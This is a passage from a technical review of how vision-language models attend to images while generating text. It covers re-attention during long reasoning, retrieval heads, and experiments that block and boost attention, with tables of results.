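Some models do attend to the image again late in their reasoning. *VisionPulse* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of attention going to the image during one answer by Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking to a question about a door and a brown square. The share was negligible at "Let's check the options" and rose at "square" and "handle", where attention concentrated on the regions showing those things. This matches the role pattern found in short answers, but it is only one example.

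They also tested the model on seven benchmarks, where its answers averaged about 1,690 tokens. From layer 17 upwards, the model could attend to at most 5% of the image tokens. Average accuracy fell only from 72.7 to 71.4 when the method picked those tokens afresh at each step, but fell to 35.7 when it picked them once, before the first word. The useful part of the image evidently changes as the answer proceeds. However, the experiment does not show that late steps need the image, because the single choice also withheld tokens from the early steps, and the drop in accuracy may have come from those.

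Attention to the image can also rise again at the final answer. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that smaller models attended to the image intermittently while reasoning and then showed sharp peaks at the answer. They divided the total image attention during the answer by the total during the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about charts, the ratio was 0.875. Because the ratio compares totals, a value near 1 means far more attention per token during the answer when the answer is much shorter than the reasoning. The ratio was lower for the 7B model on two of three benchmarks (0.793 on charts) but slightly higher on the third. Position alone predicts the lowest share of image attention at the answer, so it does not easily explain a peak there.

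Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, showed that the image's low share of attention late in reasoning can be raised. In an answer by the reasoning model Vision-R1, attention to the image had dropped to almost nothing. Inserting either a sentence such as "I have to look back" or the image itself raised it sharply at once. Across several models and benchmarks, inserting the image at intervals raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. This is compatible with the finding that removing the image late can be harmless, because removing an image the model has stopped using can leave accuracy unchanged even if using it would have helped. The new copy of the image also comes after the question and the earlier reasoning, so its tokens can take in information from both, which the original image tokens could not do if they came first.

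Models do not always return their attention to an image when they write about it. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the relevant regions did not rise late in its reasoning, even when the reasoning concerned what the images showed. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) cites a finding by Shi and colleagues that self-reflective phrases in a model's reasoning do not return its attention to the image. This seems to conflict with the result from Vision-R1, although Tian and colleagues inserted their sentences rather than having the model generate them.

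Training probably accounts for some of these differences. *Asking like Socrates* (2025) trained a model to alternate between reasoning and seeking visual evidence in satellite and aerial images, and the model's attention to the image peaked periodically in all eight randomly chosen answers. *Remember-R1* (2026) used a training method that rewards attention to the image in later steps, which slowed the decline in that attention in the middle and late parts of the reasoning. Output length is therefore not the only factor in how quickly the image's share of attention falls.

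### Retrieval at uncertain steps

In *VERA*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) linked renewed attention to the image with moments of uncertainty. They turned long documents into page images and recorded where the sentences supporting each answer appeared. For every attention head, they added up the attention on those sentences and divided it by the fraction of the image they covered. If the sentences cover 2% of the image and a head gives them 30% of its attention, the head scores 15. A head that spread all its attention evenly over the image would score 1.

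Pei and colleagues counted a head as a visual evidence retrieval head if it scored above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B, fewer than 1.65% of heads qualified, or at most 19 of 1,152. To test whether the model depended on these heads, they masked the five highest-scoring ones and compared the result with masking five random heads or five heads that specialise in recognising printed text. The table gives the F1 score (out of 100) without masking and the change from each kind of masking.

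| Benchmark | Score without masking | Change, random heads | Change, text-recognition heads | Change, retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocMath | 3.47 | +0.77 | +1.15 | −0.67 |
| Qasper | 28.37 | −1.74 | −1.62 | −9.56 |
| HotpotQA | 28.48 | −1.88 | −0.21 | −4.68 |
| MuSiQue | 9.25 | +0.23 | −1.13 | −1.49 |
| Average change | – | −0.66 | −0.45 | −4.10 |

Masking the retrieval heads clearly did more harm than either control, though more than half of the total loss came from Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers.

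Pei and colleagues measured the heads at different steps depending on the type of model. Models that answer directly attended to the relevant sentences at the first output token. In reasoning models, attention at that token was unreliable, so the researchers used the first token with an entropy above 2.0. Most steps had an entropy of 0.1 or less, and the researchers interpret the jump as the moment when the model searches the image for evidence.

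The paper's method, VERA, applies this idea. When the entropy first exceeds the threshold, VERA finds the 20 image patches that the retrieval heads attend to most, adds the text from those rows to the prompt, and restarts the answer. For the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, this improved scores by 20.1% on average, compared with 4.1% for adding random passages of similar length. On DocMath, the score rose from 15.71 to 29.02. These heads therefore do attend to useful parts of the page at the uncertain step.

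This is still limited evidence for a late return. The unmasked scores in the masking test match those of the Qwen3-VL-8B version that answers directly, and Pei and colleagues measured that version's heads at the first output token. They did not mask heads at the high-entropy step of a reasoning model, or check whether the heads point to the evidence just as well at other steps. They also do not report where that step falls. Because it is the first high-entropy step, it could come early in the reasoning.

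The trigger for retrieval is also the model's uncertainty, which is different from the token's role. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found that tokens with high entropy and narrowly focused attention included many that organise the text or plan the next step. A retrieval step may therefore come at a connective token that starts a new line of reasoning, some way before the model names anything in the image.

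### A falling baseline with peaks

A steady decline and peaks at particular roles can both be real. In this invented example, the exponentiated attention scores of the image tokens add up to 10 when the model writes a connective token and 20 when it names an object. Those of the prompt add up to 80, and each token already written adds 0.5. The image's share at step *t* is then

$$\alpha_t = \frac{10}{90 + 0.5t}\ \text{(connective)}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{20}{100 + 0.5t}\ \text{(object name)}.$$

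| Image's share at step | 20 | 220 | 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective token | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Object name | 0.182 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| Difference | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.031 |

At every step, the image's share of attention roughly doubles when the token names an object. But an object name at step 220 has a lower share than a connective token at step 20, so comparing tokens from different parts of the answer could hide the effect of role or make it appear reversed. If one token in five is an object name, the average share falls from 0.116 to 0.059 and then to 0.040. A curve averaged over many answers would show only this smooth decline, because object names come at different steps in different answers.

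The same smooth curve can appear even if position has no effect. For example, the image's share of attention might always be 0.15 at object names and 0.05 at other tokens. If half the early tokens name objects but only a tenth of the late ones do, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Reasoning that starts by describing the image and ends with a calculation would produce this kind of decline. Sammani and Deligiannis averaged by position without separating kinds of token, so the decline they measured could be partly an effect of role.

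### Separating role, position and predictability

Telling these explanations apart requires a regression on individual tokens. For token *t* of answer *i*, it could take this form:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{it}}{1-\alpha_{it}} = u_i + \beta_{r(i,t)} + f(t) + \gamma H_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the image's share. The term *u* lets each answer have its own general level of attention to the image, β is the effect of the token's role *r*, *f* is a flexible curve for position, *H* is the entropy of the next-token prediction, and ε is what remains unexplained. Log-odds separate the effect of role from the effect of the text getting longer. In the example above, the difference between an object name and a connective token shrinks from 0.082 to 0.031 in shares, but in log-odds it is log 2, or 0.69, at every step.

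Role matters in its own right if its effect persists after controlling for position and entropy. If controlling for position removes the effect, object names had a high share because they came early. If controlling for entropy removes it, they had a high share because they were hard to predict from the text. An interaction term between role and position would show whether the effect of role weakens as the answer gets longer.

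The entropy should come from a run without the image. Attending to a photograph of a strawberry makes "strawberry" easier to predict, so entropy measured with the image present is partly a result of the attention the regression is meant to explain. The regression should also include the role of the previous word, because Gupta and colleagues found that the image's share of attention stays high for one step after the fruit's name.

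Long reasoning suits this analysis better than the Fruit-Math template, in which role and predictability vary together. In a long answer, a model may name the same object several times, and the later mentions are often easy to predict. Some connective tokens, such as those that open a new line of reasoning, are hard to predict. Mentions of objects also occur both early and late in the answer, so role, position and predictability can vary separately.

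No published study appears to have fitted such a model. Gupta and colleagues separated role from position by reversing the order of the tasks, but only in short answers. The chart task, where the image's share peaked at both answers, was just as short. Raghu and Pandev come closest in long reasoning, because they controlled for answer length. Longer answers had less total attention to the image (a correlation of −0.43), but when they used both length and attention to predict whether an answer was correct, more attention still predicted a correct one in 148 of 180 fits. This separates attention from length as a predictor of errors, but it does not explain why attention varies from token to token. Most of the measurements needed to explain that already exist, since Sammani and Deligiannis recorded the image's share at every step for eight models, but each token would still need a role label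 and a text-only entropy.

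## Blocking and boosting attention at chosen tokens

Researchers test whether an answer depends on attention by changing the attention while the model writes. Blocking stops chosen positions from attending to part of the input, such as the image, and boosting makes them attend to it more. If the model relies on the role pattern, blocking the image should make the output much worse when the model is writing the fruit's name, but only slightly worse when it is writing the words before the name.

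### How blocking works

To block attention, a researcher chooses which positions will lose access to which others. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues replaced the attention score for each such pair with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the pair's attention weight becomes zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to one.

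In the toy example, the image token had a weight of 0.665, the puzzle token 0.090 and "is" itself 0.245. Blocking the image token leaves the exponentials 1 and 2.72, which give weights of 0.269 for the puzzle token and 0.731 for "is". The output moves from (7.14, 1.39) to (1.46, 4.15).

Gupta and colleagues instead define blocking as setting the blocked tokens' weights to zero after the softmax. The puzzle token and "is" keep their weights of 0.090 and 0.245, and the output shrinks to (0.49, 1.39). Both methods remove the image's contribution, but the first also enlarges every other contribution, while the second makes the head's output unusually weak. Either side effect can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Replacing attention scores with typical values is meant to reduce this problem.

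### Lazy and total blocking

When LLaVA-OneVision generates "strawberry", the most recent input token is "is". The simplest block stops only that token's position from attending to the image, in every head and layer. Gupta and colleagues call this lazy blocking, because image information can still reach that position through the puzzle, the instruction and the earlier words of the answer.

Total blocking closes this route as well. It stops every position after the image, up to and including the newest one, from attending to the image. If the image occupies the positions in *c*, the last of which is *e*, then at step *t*, for every head, every layer and every *j* in *c*,

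$$\text{lazy: } A[t,j]=0, \qquad\qquad \text{total: } A[i,j]=0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ with } e < i \le t.$$

The stored keys and values of earlier positions already contain image information, so blocking all image information requires recomputing them without the image. A block at a single word lasts one step, after which the model can attend to the image again.

The difference between the two kinds of block depends on the order of the input. In LLaVA-OneVision, total blocking stops the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far from attending to the image. In Qwen2.5-VL, where the image comes last, it affects only a few markers and the answer so far.

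### Indirect routes in earlier studies

Studies of shorter answers had already shown that the indirect routes can matter more than the direct one. Zhang and colleagues asked LLaVA models questions that could be answered in a word or short phrase, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

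In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the answer position from attending to the image made little difference, whichever window of nine layers was blocked. Stopping the question's words from attending to the image cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average in the lowest layers, and by less around layer 10. The early drop came mainly from blocking patches outside the object the question asked about, and the later one mainly from blocking patches that showed it. In the middle layers, stopping the answer position from attending to the question's words cut the probability by up to about 30%. The model seems to move general information about the image into the positions of the question's words, then add details of the relevant object, and then pass the result to the answer position.

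The small effect of blocking the direct route is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer position could still attend to the image in the other 31 layers. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the direct route in every layer during long descriptions, the score halved. They also tried starting the block at later layers. Most of the recovery came as the starting layer moved from 20 to 40, and blocks starting at layer 40 hardly changed the description.

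A single marker token can also carry image information to the text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of blocking attention in several models. One blocked the text's attention to the image tokens, and the other blocked only its attention to the marker that follows them. The table gives scores for how closely the models' captions matched human ones.

| Model | No block | Image tokens blocked | Marker blocked |
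|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Chameleon, which was trained from scratch on images and text together, stored most of the image information it needed in the marker. A researcher who blocked only the image tokens would therefore greatly underestimate how much Chameleon depends on the image. Total blocking avoids this mistake because it also cuts the marker off from the image. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the marker carried almost nothing useful.

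### Blocking the image at the fruit's name

Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image in Fruit-Math at two points, the fruit's name and the lead-in to it. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right fruit. The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.5 points.

| Block on the image | LLaVA-OV 0.5B | LLaVA-OV 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
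| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, during the lead-in | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Total blocking at the fruit's name cut accuracy from about 65% to between 15.0% and 37.3%. Total blocking during the lead-in did not reduce accuracy, even though it lasted for several steps instead of one. This is good evidence that the timing of attention to the image matters in these answers. It also suggests that the models don't need to identify the fruit during the lead-in, because restoring the image just before the name was enough to preserve accuracy.

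Three of the models scored 3.9 to 6.1 points higher with the lead-in blocked than with no block, but the gain is probably not real. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's fruit accuracy also rose, from 64.9% to 70.7%, when the researchers blocked the instruction at the handoff. The model had already written the fruit's name by then, so the block couldn't have changed it. The difference more likely comes from how the researchers generated or scored the unblocked answers. If the true unblocked accuracy is nearer 70%, the lead-in block has no effect, and the block at the name lowers accuracy slightly more than the table shows.

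In both 7B models, total blocking lowered accuracy by 18 points more than lazy blocking did. Some information about the fruit therefore reaches the name through other positions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, those positions can only be the markers after the image and the few words of the lead-in. The 3B model showed no such difference.

The smallest model did much worse under lazy blocking, at 6.4%, than under total blocking, at 31.1%. Missing information can't explain this, because lazy blocking leaves more image information in place. Gupta and colleagues report that lazy blocking made the model deny the fruit or name something from the puzzle more often, and the scorer always marks such answers wrong, but this doesn't explain why the model gave them. One possible cause is that lazy blocking cuts the newest position off from an image that all the other text positions reflect, which never happens in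 training. Whatever the cause, disruption accounts for at least 25 of the 59 points that this model lost under lazy blocking. The larger models may suffer some of the same disruption, which would make the image look more necessary than it is.

### What the models wrote without the image

When attention was fully blocked at the fruit's name, the models tended to make different kinds of errors. Gupta and colleagues sorted 927 answers per model by the true fruit and the fruit the model named, and the counts below come from that breakdown.

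LLaVA-OneVision-7B guessed, answering "banana" 579 times although only 73 of the 938 photographs show bananas. It scored 15.0%, less than the 19% it would have scored by always answering "strawberry".

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B used nouns from the puzzle in about half of its answers. It wrote that the fruit in the image was "cats", "chairs", "money" or, after a puzzle about a school hall, "exit C". The model evidently followed the template and filled in the fruit's name with a noun from the puzzle, the only other source it had. Attention to the puzzle is normally low at this point, so blocking attention may have created the link between the puzzle and the fruit's name instead of revealing an existing one.

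In 44% of its answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that there was no fruit or no image, typically by calling the fruit "not applicable". Sometimes it then added that no image had been provided, even though it could attend to the image again at those steps. The denial it had already written apparently influenced the later text more than the photograph did. In at least one case, it never reached the mathematics puzzle.

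The Qwen models also recovered in some answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote that the fruit was "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges". It produced the word "not" at the blocked step, then named the fruit correctly once the image was available again.

These recoveries point to a weakness in how the researchers timed the block. They applied it when the newest input was "is", assuming the fruit's name would come next. If the model writes "an apple", the block falls on "an", and the model writes "apple" with the image restored. The word "an" still limits the choice of fruit, but only to names that begin with a vowel sound.

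The breakdown suggests that the image was often available when a model settled on a name. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote "grapefruit" 58 times, always for a photograph of a grapefruit, which is very unlikely by guessing. The breakdown lists 513 correct names for this model, or 55%, but the table gives its accuracy as 37.3%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures are 38% and 28.5%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B shows no such gap. The size of the drop in the Qwen models therefore depends on how the scorer treats hedged answers, and their remaining accuracy is weak evidence about whether they can name a fruit without attending to it.

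### Blocking the start marker, the instruction and the earlier words

Gupta and colleagues also applied total blocking to other parts of the sequence in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives percentages of answers. "Given" means the model answered the question, whether rightly or wrongly.

| Model | Blocked part and steps | Fruit given | Fruit correct | Number given | Number correct |
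|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 93.8 | 64.9 | 83.9 | 3.8 |
| | Start marker, all steps | 100 | 71.1 | 100 | 13.6 |
| | Instruction, at the handoff | 100 | 70.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Earlier words of the answer, all steps | 25.9 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 94.0 | 64.8 | 84.2 | 3.7 |
| | Start marker, all steps | 99.9 | 67.0 | 91.3 | 12.2 |
| | Instruction, at the handoff | 99.8 | 66.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
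| | Earlier words of the answer, all steps | 67.5 | 47.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The start marker serves as a control. It draws much of the attention, but blocking it at every step did no harm. Removing much of the attention is therefore not enough to ruin an answer, which makes it more likely that the damage at the fruit's name came from losing the image in particular. Both models solved more than three times as many puzzles with the marker blocked. Gupta and colleagues describe the general improvement as slight and attribute it to removing attention to passive parts of the input, but they do not explain why arithmetic improved so much.

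Blocking attention to the instruction at the handoff had the largest effect. The block applied when the newest input was a full stop, which is the step where the models normally write the first word of the second sentence. The share of answers containing a number fell from about 84% to about 1%. The models wrote, for example, "The fruit in the image is grapes." and stopped. At that step they could still attend to the puzzle, but not to the request for a second sentence.

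This confirms that the models need the instruction at the handoff, but not that they need it more there than elsewhere, because the researchers did not report blocking it at any other single step. The model might fail just as badly if it lost the instruction before its first word, where attention to the instruction also peaks. The handoff is also unusually fragile. The recoveries show that the model can correct a wrong word in the middle of a sentence, but it can't continue after a premature end-of-answer token, so a small change in its prediction at this step can remove the whole second half of the answer.

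Blocking attention to the earlier words made LLaVA-OneVision-7B repeat itself, as in "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit". The template contains "the" several times, and a model that can attend only to its newest word and the prompt has little information about which "the" it has reached. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better on the fruit, but neither model reached a number in more than 3% of answers. Because the block covered every step, this experiment shows that the models rely on their earlier words in general, but not whether they rely on them more for some roles than for others.

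Attention to the puzzle rose when the models wrote the number, and this rise was larger than the rise at the fruit in three of the four models. None of these experiments tests whether the models need the puzzle at that step, since Gupta and colleagues report no block on the puzzle's text at any step. Accuracy would have been a poor measure for such a test, because the models solved only about 4% of the puzzles unblocked and a block could hardly have lowered that.

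One remedy would be to measure how often the written number changes, or how far its probability falls, whether or not it is correct. Blocking attention to the puzzle at the fruit's name and to the image at the number would complete the comparison. If blocking the puzzle affected only the number and blocking the image affected only the fruit's name, general disruption would no longer be a plausible explanation.

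### Blocking by part of speech

In Fruit-Math, only one kind of word depends on the image. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds by blocking attention to a video separately from nouns, verbs and prepositions. The models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, received 16 frames from each of 100 short videos together with two descriptions in Italian. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. The detail was spatial, causal or temporal, with 1,600 pairs of descriptions for each type.

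The researchers placed each description in turn where the model's response would go, rather than letting the model write freely. They added up the log-probabilities of each description's tokens and counted the description with the higher total as the model's choice. They then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in every layer. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed.

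| Video blocked from | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | Qwen, temporal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal | LLaVA, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | 8.2 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Description A | 17.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 24.6 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Description B | 15.0 | 10.9 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| Instruction and both descriptions | 26.4 | 21.6 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
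| Response | 8.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

Blocking attention from the response to the video changed few choices and moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Blocking attention from the descriptions in the prompt to the video changed many more choices. The model had evidently added information from the video to its representations of the two descriptions as it read them, and it could use that information in the response without attending to the video.

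This result probably differs from Fruit-Math, where lazy blocking at a single word of the response lowered scores by 19 to 59 points, because the tasks differ. The prompt in the video task already contains both possible answers, so the model only has to match the response to the description that fits the video. The Fruit-Math prompt doesn't name the fruit. The direct route probably matters more when a model has to produce a word than when it has to choose between words it has already read.

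Testa and colleagues then blocked attention to the video for only one part of speech at a time in the two descriptions. Blocking it for nouns consistently caused some of the largest drops in the descriptions' log-probabilities. Verbs mattered more for temporal pairs than for the others, which makes sense because those pairs depend on the order of events. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguished the two descriptions, whatever their part of speech. Overall, blocking had a stronger effect on Qwen2.5-VL.

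These results concern words in the prompt, and they suggest that a model takes up visual information mainly at nouns as it reads. They don't show that writing a noun requires more attention to the image than writing a verb. Testing that would require applying the same block to the nouns and verbs of the response, with no descriptions in the prompt to copy from.

The comparison between parts of speech also has problems. Testa and colleagues did not match the number of blocked words, and a description may well contain more nouns than verbs or prepositions. A control that blocked the same number of randomly chosen words would show whether nouns matter more than other words or are just more numerous. The result for verbs is particularly uncertain because it comes from the temporal pairs, where the models chose the right description 43% and 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.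 When the researchers asked the models to answer A or B instead, accuracy was 77% and 73%, so adding up the log-probabilities seems to introduce a wording bias. For instance, the models chose correctly in only 13% and 17% of pairs where the temporal expression was "while". In a repeat of the experiment with English translations of 200 pairs of each type, nouns remained important, but the effect of verbs was weaker.

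### Boosting the relevant source

Blocking shows what happens when a model loses a source, and boosting can show whether more attention to the right source would correct a mistake. Gupta and colleagues tried boosting on the spatial task, where LLaVA-OneVision-7B had attended mainly to the caption even when stating the relation shown in the photograph.

In every head and layer, the researchers multiplied the attention weights on the chosen source by a factor β, then rescaled all weights to sum to one. The role-timed version boosted the image at the first token of the photograph's relation and the caption at the first token of the caption's relation. For comparison, they also boosted the image at every step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

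| Model | Boost | Photograph's relation | Caption's relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 24.3 | 54.1 | 21.3 |
| | Image throughout | 15.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| | Role-timed | 52.9 | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 31.3 | 63.9 | 28.5 |
| | Image throughout | 31.8 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| | Role-timed | 39.6 | 84.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 55.7 | 81.4 | 50.7 |
| | Image throughout | 29.0 | 30.7 | 16.1 |
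| | Role-timed | 59.3 | 87.6 | 53.4 |

Role-timed boosting raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 21.3% to 49.8%, close to that of the unboosted Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, LLaVA repeated the caption's claim that a horse was in front of a truck before boosting, but afterward wrote that the image showed the horse behind the truck. The gains fit the attention measurements. LLaVA had attended to the wrong source and improved by 28.5 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already attended to the right ones and improved by only 2.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got almost half of the cases wrong after boosting, so most of its remaining errors must have another cause.

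Boosting the image throughout cut LLaVA's score to 8.6%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that boosting has to follow the role of the token. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two versions also differ in which source they boost and at how many steps. Boosting the image while the model states the caption's relation favours the wrong source, so a drop in accuracy there is expected. Boosting it at all the remaining steps also draws attention away from the instruction and the earlier words, which the model needs to produce a coherent sentence. Both 7B models lost accuracy on the photograph's own relation, which suggests that this kind of disruption contributed to the drop.

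A closer comparison would use the same sources and the same number of boosted steps but move the boosts to other words, such as the names of the two objects. If the gains disappeared, the timing of the boosts would explain them. A separate test could boost the wrong source at the original words to see whether the choice of source matters.

### The size of the boost

For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the researchers measured a share of 0.0756 for the source they boosted and used β = 50. The new share is

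$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\alpha}{(1-\alpha)+\beta\alpha} = \frac{50 \times 0.0756}{0.9244 + 3.78} = \frac{3.78}{4.7044} \approx 0.80.$$

The source's share of attention rises from about 8% to about 80%. The increase is roughly 11-fold rather than 50-fold because the attention weights must sum to one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an initial share of 7.18% and β = 200 give a new share of about 94%.

The natural changes in attention are far smaller. In Fruit-Math, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention to the image was only 0.061 higher at the fruit's name than in the lead-in. Doubling the attention weights on the image would be enough to produce a rise of that size from a starting level of 0.0756. The table compares this doubling with the factors that Gupta and colleagues tested on the same model.

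| Boost factor β | 1 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share after boosting | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both relations correct | 21.3% | not reported | at least 48.7% | 49.8% | at least 48.7% |

Accuracy hardly varied between β = 20 and β = 100, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a finely tuned factor. But these factors are all far above the natural range. Accuracy might already rise at β = 2, in which case ordinary shifts in attention would be large enough to determine the answer. Or it might stay near 21% until the source dominates the calculation. Testing a few values between 1 and 20 would show which is true, since the reported factors can't.

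A large boost also takes much more attention away from the other sources than a natural shift does. At β = 50, every other source keeps only about a fifth of its attention (1/4.70), whereas a natural rise of 0.061 would take away 7%. So when boosting the image helps LLaVA state the photograph's relation, the reason may be that the model attends more to the photograph or that it has lost most of its attention to the misleading caption. Blocking the caption at only that step, without boosting anything, would help separate the two explanations.

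The calculation also assumes that every head started with the average share. The researchers rescaled each head separately, so boosting had no effect on a head that gave the source no attention. If half of the heads started at 0.151 and the other half at zero, the average share after boosting would be 0.45 instead of 0.80. That would still be a rise of 0.37, about six times the natural rise. Redirecting only selected heads allows a narrower test, because boosting every head also pushes attention towards the source in heads that may never change with the token's role.

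Role-timed boosting therefore shows that strongly increasing attention to the right source at the right word can improve these models' answers. This supports misplaced attention as an explanation for LLaVA's errors, but doesn't establish whether attention shifts of the usual size determine what the models write.

### Boosting at uncertain tokens

When to boost can also depend on the model's uncertainty. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, noticed that entropy in the upper layers was high for invented objects such as a "traffic light", lower for objects in the photograph, and low for words like "the" and "at". Their method estimates the next word from the model's intermediate vectors and boosts the image only in upper layers where the entropy of that estimate exceeds a threshold. It gives more of the boost to image patches that resemble the newest token.

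On LLaVA-1.5, the selective boost outperformed PAI, an earlier method that boosts attention to the whole image at every step. Without boosting, 56.6% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the photograph, compared with 54.8% with PAI and 43.6% with the selective boost. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, accuracy was 74.8% without boosting, 74.6% with PAI and 77.1% with the selective boost. These figures leave out a correction to the output probabilities that both methods can apply.

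As in the spatial task, selective boosting did better than constant boosting, although constant boosting did little harm here. But the two methods also direct attention to different places, act in different layers and boost by different amounts, so timing may account for only part of the gap. Lei and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of timing when they varied the entropy threshold within their own method. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a threshold of 0.1 worked better than 0.05, which triggers the boost more often, or 0.15, which triggers it less often.

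Uncertainty overlaps with role in this method because connective words rarely reach the entropy threshold, but it no longer tracks role when the model is confidently wrong. In one caption, LLaVA-1.5 wrote "plane" for a photograph without a plane, and the entropy was too low to trigger the boost. A trigger based on role would have acted there, because "plane" names an object. It is less certain that the extra attention would have removed the plane, since the invented microwave remained in the captions when Wang and colleagues masked the patches the model had attended to.

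## Attention heads that follow the region being described

Attention can move from one part of an image to another while the image's total share of attention stays the same. Detecting this movement requires knowing which region each part of the answer describes. Gandikota and Bau therefore used comic strips, where each part of a description normally belongs to one panel.

### Reading order in the middle layers

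The researchers joined six consecutive comic panels side by side and gave the strip to Qwen3-VL-8B as a single image. In the first experiment, every panel carried a random letter, and the model had to give the letter on a particular panel. A second version of the question began with "Read the comic in reverse", which made the model count from the right. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal vector under the plain question from its average under the reverse question. The difference is a direction that represents reading backwards.

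They then asked the plain question again and added the direction at one layer at a time. Adding it at one of layers 20 to 28 switched the answer from the first panel to the last in up to 97% of cases. In other layers it made no difference. When they added the direction throughout free descriptions, 65% began with the last panel.

The same method reached 91.3% accuracy for full reversal but only about 40% for other panel orders, even though the model followed all 720 possible orders perfectly when the prompt spelled them out. Something more flexible than a single direction must therefore lead the model to a particular panel, so Gandikota and Bau examined the attention heads next.

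### Scoring the heads

They asked what was happening in each panel in turn, this time without letters. For each question, they recorded attention from the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model writes its first word. Every head then has a 6×6 matrix, with a row for each panel in question and a column for each panel the head can attend to. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

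$$G(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}(h)$$

Here *A* with indices *k* and *j* is the average attention, over 500 strips, that head *h* gives to panel *j* when the question is about panel *k*. A head with these invented values for a three-panel strip scores (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.60)/3 = 0.50.

| Question about | Attention to panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
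| Panel 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Panel 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The score depends on both how much attention a head gives the image and how well that attention follows the question. In the three-panel case, a head that always gives every panel 0.20 scores 0.20. A head that gives 0.10 to the right panel and nothing to the others scores only 0.10, although it follows the question perfectly. With six panels, a head whose attention doesn't depend on the question can score at most 1/6, or 0.167. A score above that therefore proves that the head's attention shifts with the question, but a head with a lower score may or may not do this. Most heads scored below 0.05, and a few scored above 0.5.

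Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring heads "gaze heads". Most of them are in layers 20 to 28, where the reading-order direction also worked. This fits a finding by Sammani and Deligiannis, who removed the image from the later layers of the same model. The model lost far more accuracy when they removed it from the last fifteen layers, which include most of layers 20 to 28, than when they removed it from the last ten.

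The gaze heads also followed the description when the prompt didn't ask about a particular panel. As the model described a strip from left to right, their attention stayed on the first panel, moved to the second within a few tokens of when the description did, and continued panel by panel to the sixth. When the model described the strip in reverse, their attention also moved in reverse, which a fixed scan of the image would not have done. The researchers weighted attention by the size of the value vectors for this measurement, so a large attention weight on a position with a small value vector counted for little.

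These results show that attention follows the topic of a passage, which is different from the role of each token. A panel's description contains both object names and connective words, and the measurements don't separate them. For photographs, Gandikota and Bau averaged attention over whole passages, such as the 50 tokens about "notebooks and pen". The gaze heads might attend to the notebooks just as strongly at "the" as at "notebooks".

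### Redirecting the gaze heads

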